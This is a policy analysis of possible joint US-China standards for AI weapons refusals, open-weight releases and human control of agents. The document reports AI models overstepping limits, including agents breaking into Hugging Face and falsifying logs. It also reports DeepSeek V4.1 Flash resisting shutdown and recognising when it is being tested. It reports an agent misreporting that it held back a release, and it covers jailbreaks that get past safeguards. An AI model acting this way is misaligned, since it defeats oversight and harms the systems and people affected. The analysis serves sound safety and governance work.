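| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly helping stronger groups, such as teams with experts, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did | Opus 4.7 does not cross it (April 2026) |
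| OpenAI High | Giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High |
| OpenAI Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | OpenAI presented its GPT-5.5 tests as ruling this out |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Gemini 3 Pro does not reach it (November 2025) |
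| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia red line | Lowering the barriers to getting and spreading harmful biological agents | No tested model crossed a red line (July 2025) |

The lower American thresholds are quite similar. CB-1, High and Google's level all describe a model that helps someone without much expertise or money, and a common rule for strangers could start from that description. The upper thresholds are less alike, and Google has published no equivalent of CB-2 or Critical.

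OpenAI makes the clearest comparison, asking how much a model helps relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Like California's exclusion of other AI models, this prevents one lax release from loosening the standard for everyone. But a trial can't recreate the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues approximated it by blocking chatbots and AI search summaries, but their control group could still use everything people had posted online since then.

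All these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a technical workshop, argues that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, according to Anterola and colleagues. It has also written that on a very literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" give significant help, and that it will probably revise the wording. Its current policy no longer states in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so an outside auditor would have little to check.

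OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 suggests a way to deal with the vagueness. The company added the safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached High, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. A joint standard could likewise require safeguards for any model that scores above an agreed level on a knowledge test, unless its developer can show that it gives beginners no material help. The Beijing scientists' red line also puts the burden of proof on developers.

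#### Yellow and red lines

The Chinese framework sets *red lines*, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and *yellow lines*, which warn that a model is getting close to one. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. For biology, the framework prescribes two public knowledge tests, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, as described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both tests came from American research groups.

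The yellow line was partly a response to American practice. *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024) introduced it to complement existing frameworks such as Anthropic's scaling policy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adopted the same lines and called for earlier triggers for open-weight models. Their group included staff of Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, so at least one leading Chinese developer has helped write thresholds that an American company would recognise. However, the framework is voluntary, and so are the American thresholds, except where California's law requires a company to follow its own plan.

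### How American and Chinese models have done

The most cited comparison of safeguards comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In September 2025, it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

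A gap that large is unlikely to be a statistical accident. But the announcement gives no separate figure for weapons requests, and all the models are more than a year old. CAISI is also a government body with a stake in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Beijing won't accept test results as neutral if US officials present them that way.

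CAISI's later work on Chinese models has mostly measured ability. Its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, covered hacking, software, science and mathematics, and found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and reported no refusal score.

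DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro to be about as good as American models that were two months old. They differed from CAISI's results because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included questions that are not public. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. A joint test should follow all of CAISI's practices, since either side could otherwise pick the questions on which its own companies do well.

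In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 in the week after its release, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. On 41 tasks, K3 never reached the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

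Those figures compare the models' abilities, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against its own risk thresholds. In July 2025 it reported that every model it evaluated was in the green or yellow zone, below the red line, in all seven areas of risk (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). The February 2026 update of that report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered five areas and left out biology.

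None of these results shows how often current American and Chinese models refuse the requests in the draft rule. The governments have working methods for comparing models but have published little on the comparison needed for a weapons rule.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers a fraction *p* of forbidden requests, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers need 299 tests with no failures to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all 299 with probability 0.99<sup>299</sup>, which is just under 0.05. To show a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, they need 2,995. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

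The stricter figure matters because users can try again. If a model refuses 95 percent of the time, the share in China's standard, the probability that it will comply at least once in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92 percent. To keep that probability below 5 percent, the model may fail only about once in 1,000 requests. Fifty tries is not many. Business Standard reported that in one case Anthropic found, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

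#### Good models that fail the test

A test that allows no failures will reject many good models. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests, ten times better than a 1 percent limit requires, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 requests. The problem gets worse if the model has to pass separate tests for biological, chemical and nuclear requests in both English and Chinese, six tests in all.

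Testers can fix this by asking more questions and allowing a failure or two. Under each design in the table, a model that fails 1 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a single test.

| Questions per test | Failures allowed | Good model passes one test | Good model passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 17% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 85% |

The last design needs 3,768 questions in total. The computing cost would be trivial for a large developer, but writing that many good questions and having experts judge the unclear answers would cost much more.

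#### When tests are not independent

All these figures are valid only if the test results are independent, and often they aren't. Testers tend to write one scenario and then reword it. If 300 questions are 30 scenarios in ten versions each, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a scenario, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests. With no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent.

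The figure for 50 tries can be too high or too low because the formula assumes that each try is independent. If a model always refuses 95 percent of questions and always answers the other 5 percent, repeating a refused question will never produce an answer. A user who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Jailbreaks violate the assumption most, because a technique that works on one request will often work on nearly all of them, as DeepSeek's 94 percent suggests. No number of ordinary questions will reveal that weakness, so a joint test also needs a red team with a fixed amount of time, and the governments should report its results separately.

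### Two languages and harmless questions

A model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in Chinese, because developers train models to refuse using examples, and they have more examples in some languages than in others. Testers should report a separate score for each language. If a model never fails in English but fails 2 percent of the time in Chinese, its average failure rate across the two languages is 1 percent, which hides the difference between them.

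Native speakers with scientific training should write half the questions in English and half in Chinese, then translate each half into the other language. Translating one side's questions would be the quickest way to get a matching set, but a literal translation can sound odd enough for a model to treat it differently. The writers should also include requests that mix the two languages, as many bilingual scientists do when they write.

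The same expert teams would have to write harmless questions. A 5 percent limit on wrongful refusals, China's figure, could be very disruptive in biology. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous. A model that refuses 95 percent of the dangerous questions and 5 percent of the rest stops 95 dangerous requests and turns away 49,995 legitimate ones, or about 526 for each dangerous request it stops.

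Harmless test questions are more useful when they closely resemble forbidden ones. Nearly every model will explain what a vaccine is, so that question does little to distinguish one model from another. A better test pairs each forbidden question with one that uses most of the same words but describes an ordinary problem from a hospital or a farm.

Even specialists will disagree about some requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research is dual-use, and Anthropic found links to a military research institute. According to The Indian Express, the company admits that it could not always tell weapons work from medicine in such cases, and chose to block. If the two countries' reviewers disagree about a request, it should not count toward the pass mark.

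### Models that recognise tests

A good score is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, including tests of whether it would accept being shut down. The group warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use. Fangcun said DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access (Geo News, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026).

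Fangcun tested agents, and refusals of weapons questions may not change in the same way. But the effect on the statistics could be large. If a model recognises 80 percent of 299 questions as test questions and refuses them all for that reason, only about 60 questions measure its normal behavior. If it also refuses those 60, the results rule out failure rates above about 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent possible if all 299 counted.

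Test questions are often easy to spot because they are short, blunt and unlike anything a real user would write. Testers can hide them in longer, ordinary-looking conversations and send them through normal customer accounts over several weeks. They can also run the same request with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model refuses less often without those signs, it behaves better under observation, and the lower refusal rate should count as its score.

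A developer that has seen a test could also cause the problem on purpose, by training a model to refuse the test's exact questions. This is one reason to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. China's standard already requires developers to update their question banks every month, but the developers own those banks, so a company can still train on its own test.

### Comparing results without sharing the questions

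Neither government will give the other a list of its most worrying weapons questions, because a good list would show which routes to a weapon its experts take seriously. Both sides also have to keep their questions secret from the developers of the models they test. When Chinese testers send a question to a closed American model, it goes to the developer's servers, where the company can read it. American testers can run an open-weight Chinese model without going through its developer, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers, so the Chinese side would reveal more of its questions.

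The two sides could still compare their tests by running them on the same models. Each would try its own secret questions on perhaps ten open-weight models that both can run themselves, and publish only the scores. If a model refuses 80 percent of the American questions and 88 percent of the Chinese ones, the Chinese test is easier for that model. If the same holds for all ten, the governments can work out which Chinese pass mark corresponds to a given American one.

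CAISI already uses a more refined version of this idea to compare models' abilities. Its method, *item response theory*, comes from the testing of students. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

If enough models take both tests, statisticians can put the two sets of questions on one scale without reading them. For refusals, θ would stand for how cautious a model is and δ for how hard a request is to recognise as forbidden. The method fails if the tests measure different things. A Chinese test that counted political as well as weapons questions would rank the models differently, and no formula could convert its pass mark.

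Each side would also want to know that the other had not swapped in easier questions after seeing the scores. Before testing begins, both could publish a digital fingerprint of their question banks, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint would not show whether the questions were any good, so the governments could exchange a small set of retired or deliberately harmless examples, similar to the VCT, which tests troubleshooting without explicitly hazardous material.

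Software may eventually make closer cooperation possible. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has announced that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for analyzing data without seeing it. In principle, such tools could test one side's secret model on the other side's secret questions and release only the score. Each government would first have to trust the code, which is unlikely while they are arguing over backdoors. They can compare scores from the same ten downloadable models without that trust, because each side can run every model itself.

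## Applying the rule to models anyone can download

Most safeguards on a model stop working once its developer publishes the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, ban suspicious users and repair a safeguard after someone gets around it. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. The published weights still include any refusals the developer trained into the model, but users can often remove these easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by AISI, the British testing institute. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had already altered specifically to lack safeguards.

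Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

A refusal rate is a much weaker measure of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. It measures how often the model refuses people who leave its safeguards in place, and someone who wants a weapon has good reason to remove them. A weapons rule for open-weight models therefore has to limit the models' capabilities, and developers have to meet that limit before publishing the weights.

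### Why the burden would fall mostly on China

The strongest American models are available only through their developers, while most leading Chinese developers publish weights. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model. In its May 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 159, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores 152. American companies also publish weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141, and Google has released its small Gemma 4 model with some restrictions on use.

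Not all Chinese models are open either. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba sold access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing it. Still, a limit on publishing dangerous models would require little change from Anthropic or OpenAI and a great deal from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. MacCarthy and Schonander list the approach to open-source models among the questions the two governments need to address to get their dialogue on the right path.

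### How long the delay lasts

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier edition of the comparison put the lag at three months. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The two organizations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag is growing again.

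Individual models vary widely around these averages. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards against weapons misuse. Two months later, Alibaba published a Qwen model with a slightly higher general score on Epoch AI's index (146, compared with 143). By contrast, Kimi K2.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on the index more than eight months after GPT-5's release. The margins of error are wide enough that neither match is certain, and a general score is a poor measure of ability in virology.

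AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. But if the delay in biology is similar, a dangerous biological ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in a model anyone can download within two to eight months, unless open-model developers withhold it. Software companies can use that time to fix security holes, but it is far too short to start screening DNA orders in countries that don't already do so, or to develop a vaccine.

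### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, leaving little for anyone to recover later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They compiled a list of terms from papers on risky biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

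The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to biology questions one at a time, and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge. The team then tried to teach the models the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million *tokens* (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtering remained effective, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

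The result is promising, but it has serious limits for a weapons rule:

- The models were tiny by current standards, and the team did not train them to compete even with the best models of their size.
- The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a well-funded group could try much harder.
- When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage. No safeguard they tried withstood every attack.
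- The questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, which is some way from the ability to help a person make one.

The questions came from WMDP-Bio, one of the two biology tests that the voluntary Chinese framework prescribes. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on that test scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to remove the questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question, and a joint standard would have to exclude such questions too.

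#### Moonshot's attempt at a much larger scale

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had filtered hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with over 400 times as many parameters as those in the study. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

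The filter may have achieved so little because Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills, which hacking relies on heavily. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from general science, since a model can't work out every laboratory detail from it. Only a test on a large model would settle this, and the developers that publish the largest models are best placed to run one.

Tencent similarly removed hacking material from the training of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, who calls this approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". The cuts by Moonshot and Tencent concerned hacking, so they are only indirect evidence of what Chinese developers would accept for biology.

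### Deciding before release

Developers could also test a model for the worst that users could do with it, and publish the weights only if it passes. DeepSeek adopted such a policy on 3 December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

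According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing, it will test the model with the online service's protections switched off. This test is the right starting point, but users can also remove the model's refusals and train it on new material, so testers should try both.

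DeepSeek's policy is stricter for models that come closer to the best available in each area of risk. If a model matches or exceeds the best available, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless the company's analysis finds a margin of safety, according to a Bulgarian report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Moonshot makes a similar comparison and says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

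A joint weapons rule needs a fixed limit on ability rather than a comparison with the frontier. Suppose American closed models become able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and then improve further. Six months later, a Chinese model with the original ability would be behind the frontier, so under a comparative rule it would face less scrutiny even though it was just as dangerous.

DeepSeek also says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgment, and it checks its own margin of safety. Even so, the policy is a big step for the industry. The Bulgarian report cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, had published safety results.

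#### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model online first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026, and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about security holes in their systems before it published the weights in August. Such warnings help because the organizations can fix the holes. No comparable repair exists for a dangerous fact about a virus, so in biology a delay helps mainly by giving testers more time.

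Several Chinese scholars want the state to set the stages. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University to let developers file basic models with a regulator, require security assessments for frontier models, and generally keep the most sensitive ones closed. Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state fund, proposes a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Her proposal is very close to the rule Washington would want, and Chinese negotiators could present it as a Chinese idea, but it isn't government policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same July speech, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

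Washington has even less to build on. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-source models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

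### Duties on download sites and cloud companies

Governments could require the companies that distribute or run open-weight models to refuse any that failed the test. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban could apply to Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that ordinary companies would then avoid a dangerous model as they avoid other things on the dark web. American law does not reach offshore computing centers, which the article gives as a reason to cooperate with China.

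The duty would work best for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users would have to rent computing power from a company that could refuse to run it. The duty would be much less effective for small models, which people can copy privately and run at home.

Modified versions are also a problem, because no site could have experts examine them all. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 on Hugging Face. It would be more practical to test the original model first, since removing a model's refusals doesn't give it dangerous knowledge it lacked. The site could then check only the versions advertised as having extra training in biology or safeguards removed.

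Both countries would have to take part. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies, according to The Wire China. If only American sites refused to host a model, its developer could still distribute it from China.

### Does publishing the weights make checking easier?

In the same article, Chinese AI policy researcher Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, a lead author on the filtering study, argue that open-weight models are unusually well suited to US-China cooperation. Researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to trust the other or build special equipment. They suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later write shared standards for high-risk models.

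American practice supports the claim about access. CAISI has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it probably had the greatest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release. But inspectors can learn less from a published model than Loke and Casper imply. The weights don't show what was in the training data, so an inspector who finds no dangerous knowledge can't be sure that the model has none.

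The more serious weakness is that an inspection that begins after publication comes too late to undo the harm. It can show that a developer broke the rule, and it could lead to a penalty or stricter treatment of the developer's next model. That may be enough when each violation is small, but not when a single release could permanently give everyone help with a biological weapon.

The argument becomes much stronger if the inspection happens before publication. A developer that plans to publish its weights in a month gives up very little by letting foreign testers examine them now. Its competitors will soon have them anyway, so the fear of copying that makes American companies guard their closed models hardly applies. The two governments could agree to make developers keep a frontier model's weights private for 30 days while testers from both countries examine it, and to forbid publication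 if the model exceeds the limit. American testers would see far more Chinese models than Chinese testers would see American ones, so Beijing would presumably want some way of checking closed American models in return.

### Objections to limiting release

#### Openness

Microsoft (2026) published an open letter in August arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can't always detect when those models go wrong. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks such benefits are overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

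The case for openness is strong for hacking, where thousands of companies have to defend their own systems. It is weaker for biological weapons, because far fewer people develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, and AI developers could check who they are and give them access to a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could provide this access with a filtered model by connecting it to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is logged in.

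Another defense of openness is that publishing the largest models changes little. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. But that power is cheap to rent. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the American models used for comparison.

#### Industrial policy

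China has good economic reasons to keep publishing weights. Its developers have much less computing power than their American rivals and benefit when programmers around the world improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. A Z.ai executive said his company has to be open to enter the American market, because people there won't accept a Chinese company's hosted service.

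A limit on weapons knowledge would leave most of these advantages intact. A factory that uses Qwen to write software doesn't need instructions for modifying a virus. The limit would burden drug companies that want to run a biology model on their own computers, and developers that had to retrain a model after it failed. Beijing supports open models, but it might not oppose limits on them. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support has contributed substantially to these models' success but may not continue. The commerce ministry has already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

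#### The global South

Poorer countries would lose out from a US-China limit on downloadable models without having had a say in it. These models are popular in Africa and Latin America, partly because a university or hospital can adapt one to local needs without paying for each use. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based organization through which China promises to widen access to AI. Many of them could see the limit as two rich powers keeping the best technology for themselves.

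The American security think tank CNAS (2026) replies that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage over the countries that depend on them. This is a reason for those countries to use several suppliers, but it is a weak argument for closed models. An American company can cut off a hosted service overnight, whereas nobody can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. A better reply is that an epidemic would probably do the most damage where health systems are weakest. To make that reply credible, the two governments should restrict only weapons knowledge and let scientists in poorer countries apply for access to the hosted versions.

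### A release decision from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to offer a new model online and also publish its weights. The results and limits in this example are invented. For the hosted service, testers ask 628 forbidden biology questions, and the model may answer at most two. For the weights, they turn off every safeguard and ask 300 questions about laboratory problems, and the model may score at most 40 percent.

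| Version | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all safeguards on | Answers 1 of 628 forbidden questions | The developer may offer it online |
| Original model, safeguards off | Scores 52% on laboratory problems | The weights stay private |
| Version trained on filtered data, safeguards off | Scores 33% on laboratory problems | The developer may publish the weights |

With 300 questions, the margin of error is a little over five percentage points, so the filtered version's true score is probably below 39 percent, which is within the limit. If it had scored 36 percent, its true score could have been above 40, and the testers would have needed more questions before approving it.

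When the testers give the filtered version relevant research papers, its score rises to 55 percent. O'Brien and colleagues think a model offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the papers could read them without the model. But a beginner may not understand them, and the reviewers of the draft rule were divided over help that explains which published fact solves a problem.

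If the governments counted a model's score when it has access to papers, almost no capable model could pass, because any model that reads well can use a document. China would almost certainly reject a rule that ended open release. It is more realistic to count only the score without papers and accept some remaining risk. The developer then publishes the filtered version and offers the original only online, where it can still watch for misuse. Because this means paying to train a model twice, the developer will probably filter the data before training next time.

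## Keeping models under human control and reporting incidents

American and Chinese officials both say that people must stay in control of AI, but a tester can't measure "human control" until someone turns it into things an agent and its operator must do. Four requirements would cover most of it:

- The agent stops when its operator tells it to.
- It stays within the task and the systems that its operator has authorized.
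- It leaves records that it cannot alter.
- A named person or company operates it and answers for what it does.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

The best-known failure is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

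Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. The portal belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Chinese companies have disclosed much less. In October, a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents on infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud had repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as which entrances people use at parks and zoos. It recorded 2,818 attempts over eleven days, most of which failed, and found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main safeguards. Tencent acknowledged unintended browsing and said the agents came from its evaluations of other companies' models. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, this appears to be the first such incident that a major Chinese company has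 acknowledged. It was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders found it before Tencent said anything publicly.

### Turning control into tests

#### Stopping

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, found in its October assessment that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was clearly safer than earlier DeepSeek models. But when testers warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent, according to The Straits Times. The true rates could be higher, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

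A joint test should use the harder version, since an operator in an emergency may not have told the agent in advance how to treat a shutdown. Even a 2 percent failure rate is too high for a large group of agents. With 700 agents each failing independently at that rate, about 14 would keep running. The operator therefore needs a way to stop agents without their cooperation, such as cutting off their computing power and network access from outside. Testers should give the order in the middle of a long task and measure how long every agent, and every program the agents started, takes to stop.

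Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, also thinks that training a model to behave is not enough and that running models need outside monitoring, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

#### Staying within the task

An AI agent on a long task condenses its notes as it works. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which the condensed notes keep the goal but drop a prohibition, and the agent then does what was prohibited. In one test, two models received the same faulty notes about five suspicious accounts. hy4-preview asked a manager to approve suspending the accounts, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended them at once. In another case, an agent reported that it was holding back a release and then published it on its next turn.

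Fangcun saw a related failure during a long task, when the DeepSeek model stopped another agent's program to free up memory even though the testers had told it not to interfere.

Operators can prevent much of this by enforcing limits outside the model. If the agent cannot suspend accounts until a person approves, the limit holds even if its notes omit it. Tests should run long enough for the agent to condense its notes at least once, because a ten-minute test would miss the problem.

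#### Keeping records

The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so a log is reliable only if a separate system writes it. The log should also record what the agent saw, because investigators need that to work out why something went wrong.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 208 sessions in which agents built on five models caused harm. Of the 118 sessions with a known cause, 94 went wrong because the task called for the harmful step or because the agent never identified the danger. But DeepSeek V4 Flash identified the danger and went ahead anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. An operator can quickly fix a badly worded task, but a model that goes ahead after identifying a danger may need retraining.

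#### Naming an operator

The Tencent case shows why the rule should name an operator. Tencent ran the agents, other companies had developed the models, and Alibaba owned the service the agents were trying to use. The simplest rule would make whoever starts an agent responsible for it and require the developer to help investigate the model. This would work well for companies and for people who rent computing power, but badly for someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because nobody may know who that person is until after the damage is done.

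All four requirements apply to agents that people can still test and understand. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than people in every field (VOA). If he is right, passing these tests would be little evidence that people could control such a system, and the governments would need to revise the tests as models improve.

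### What "controllable" means in Beijing and Washington

In official Chinese texts, the word *kekong* ("controllable") covers more than the four requirements. In April 2025, Xi called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" and emphasized the government's role in ensuring this, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon*. Chinese technology policy also uses the word for products whose supply a foreign government can't cut off.

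State control is a long-standing aim in China. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing favors growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. An American negotiator who signed a text requiring "controllable AI" might therefore appear to endorse censorship.

China's May 2026 guidelines on agents also protect users. Developers should tell users about decisions an agent makes by itself, and users should keep the final say, according to The Standard. The state has separate powers over high-risk uses such as healthcare and public safety. For these, City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* lists mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. Low-risk sectors can regulate themselves. The guidelines also aim for 70 percent adoption of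 agents across major industries by 2027, so Beijing has an economic reason to want agents that businesses can trust.

American policy leaves most oversight to developers and their customers. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a source cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Anthropic has gone further and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and hasn't proposed such monitors.

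The two approaches overlap on what an agent must be able to do. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. A joint text could require all operators to be able to stop their agents, and let each country decide when officials may order them to do so. The Chinese version should specify who has control instead of relying on *kekong* ("controllable").

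### What should trigger a notice

The two governments want an incident channel because even well-tested agents will sometimes fail. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal as limited to national security events, which would let each government decide that its own accident didn't qualify.

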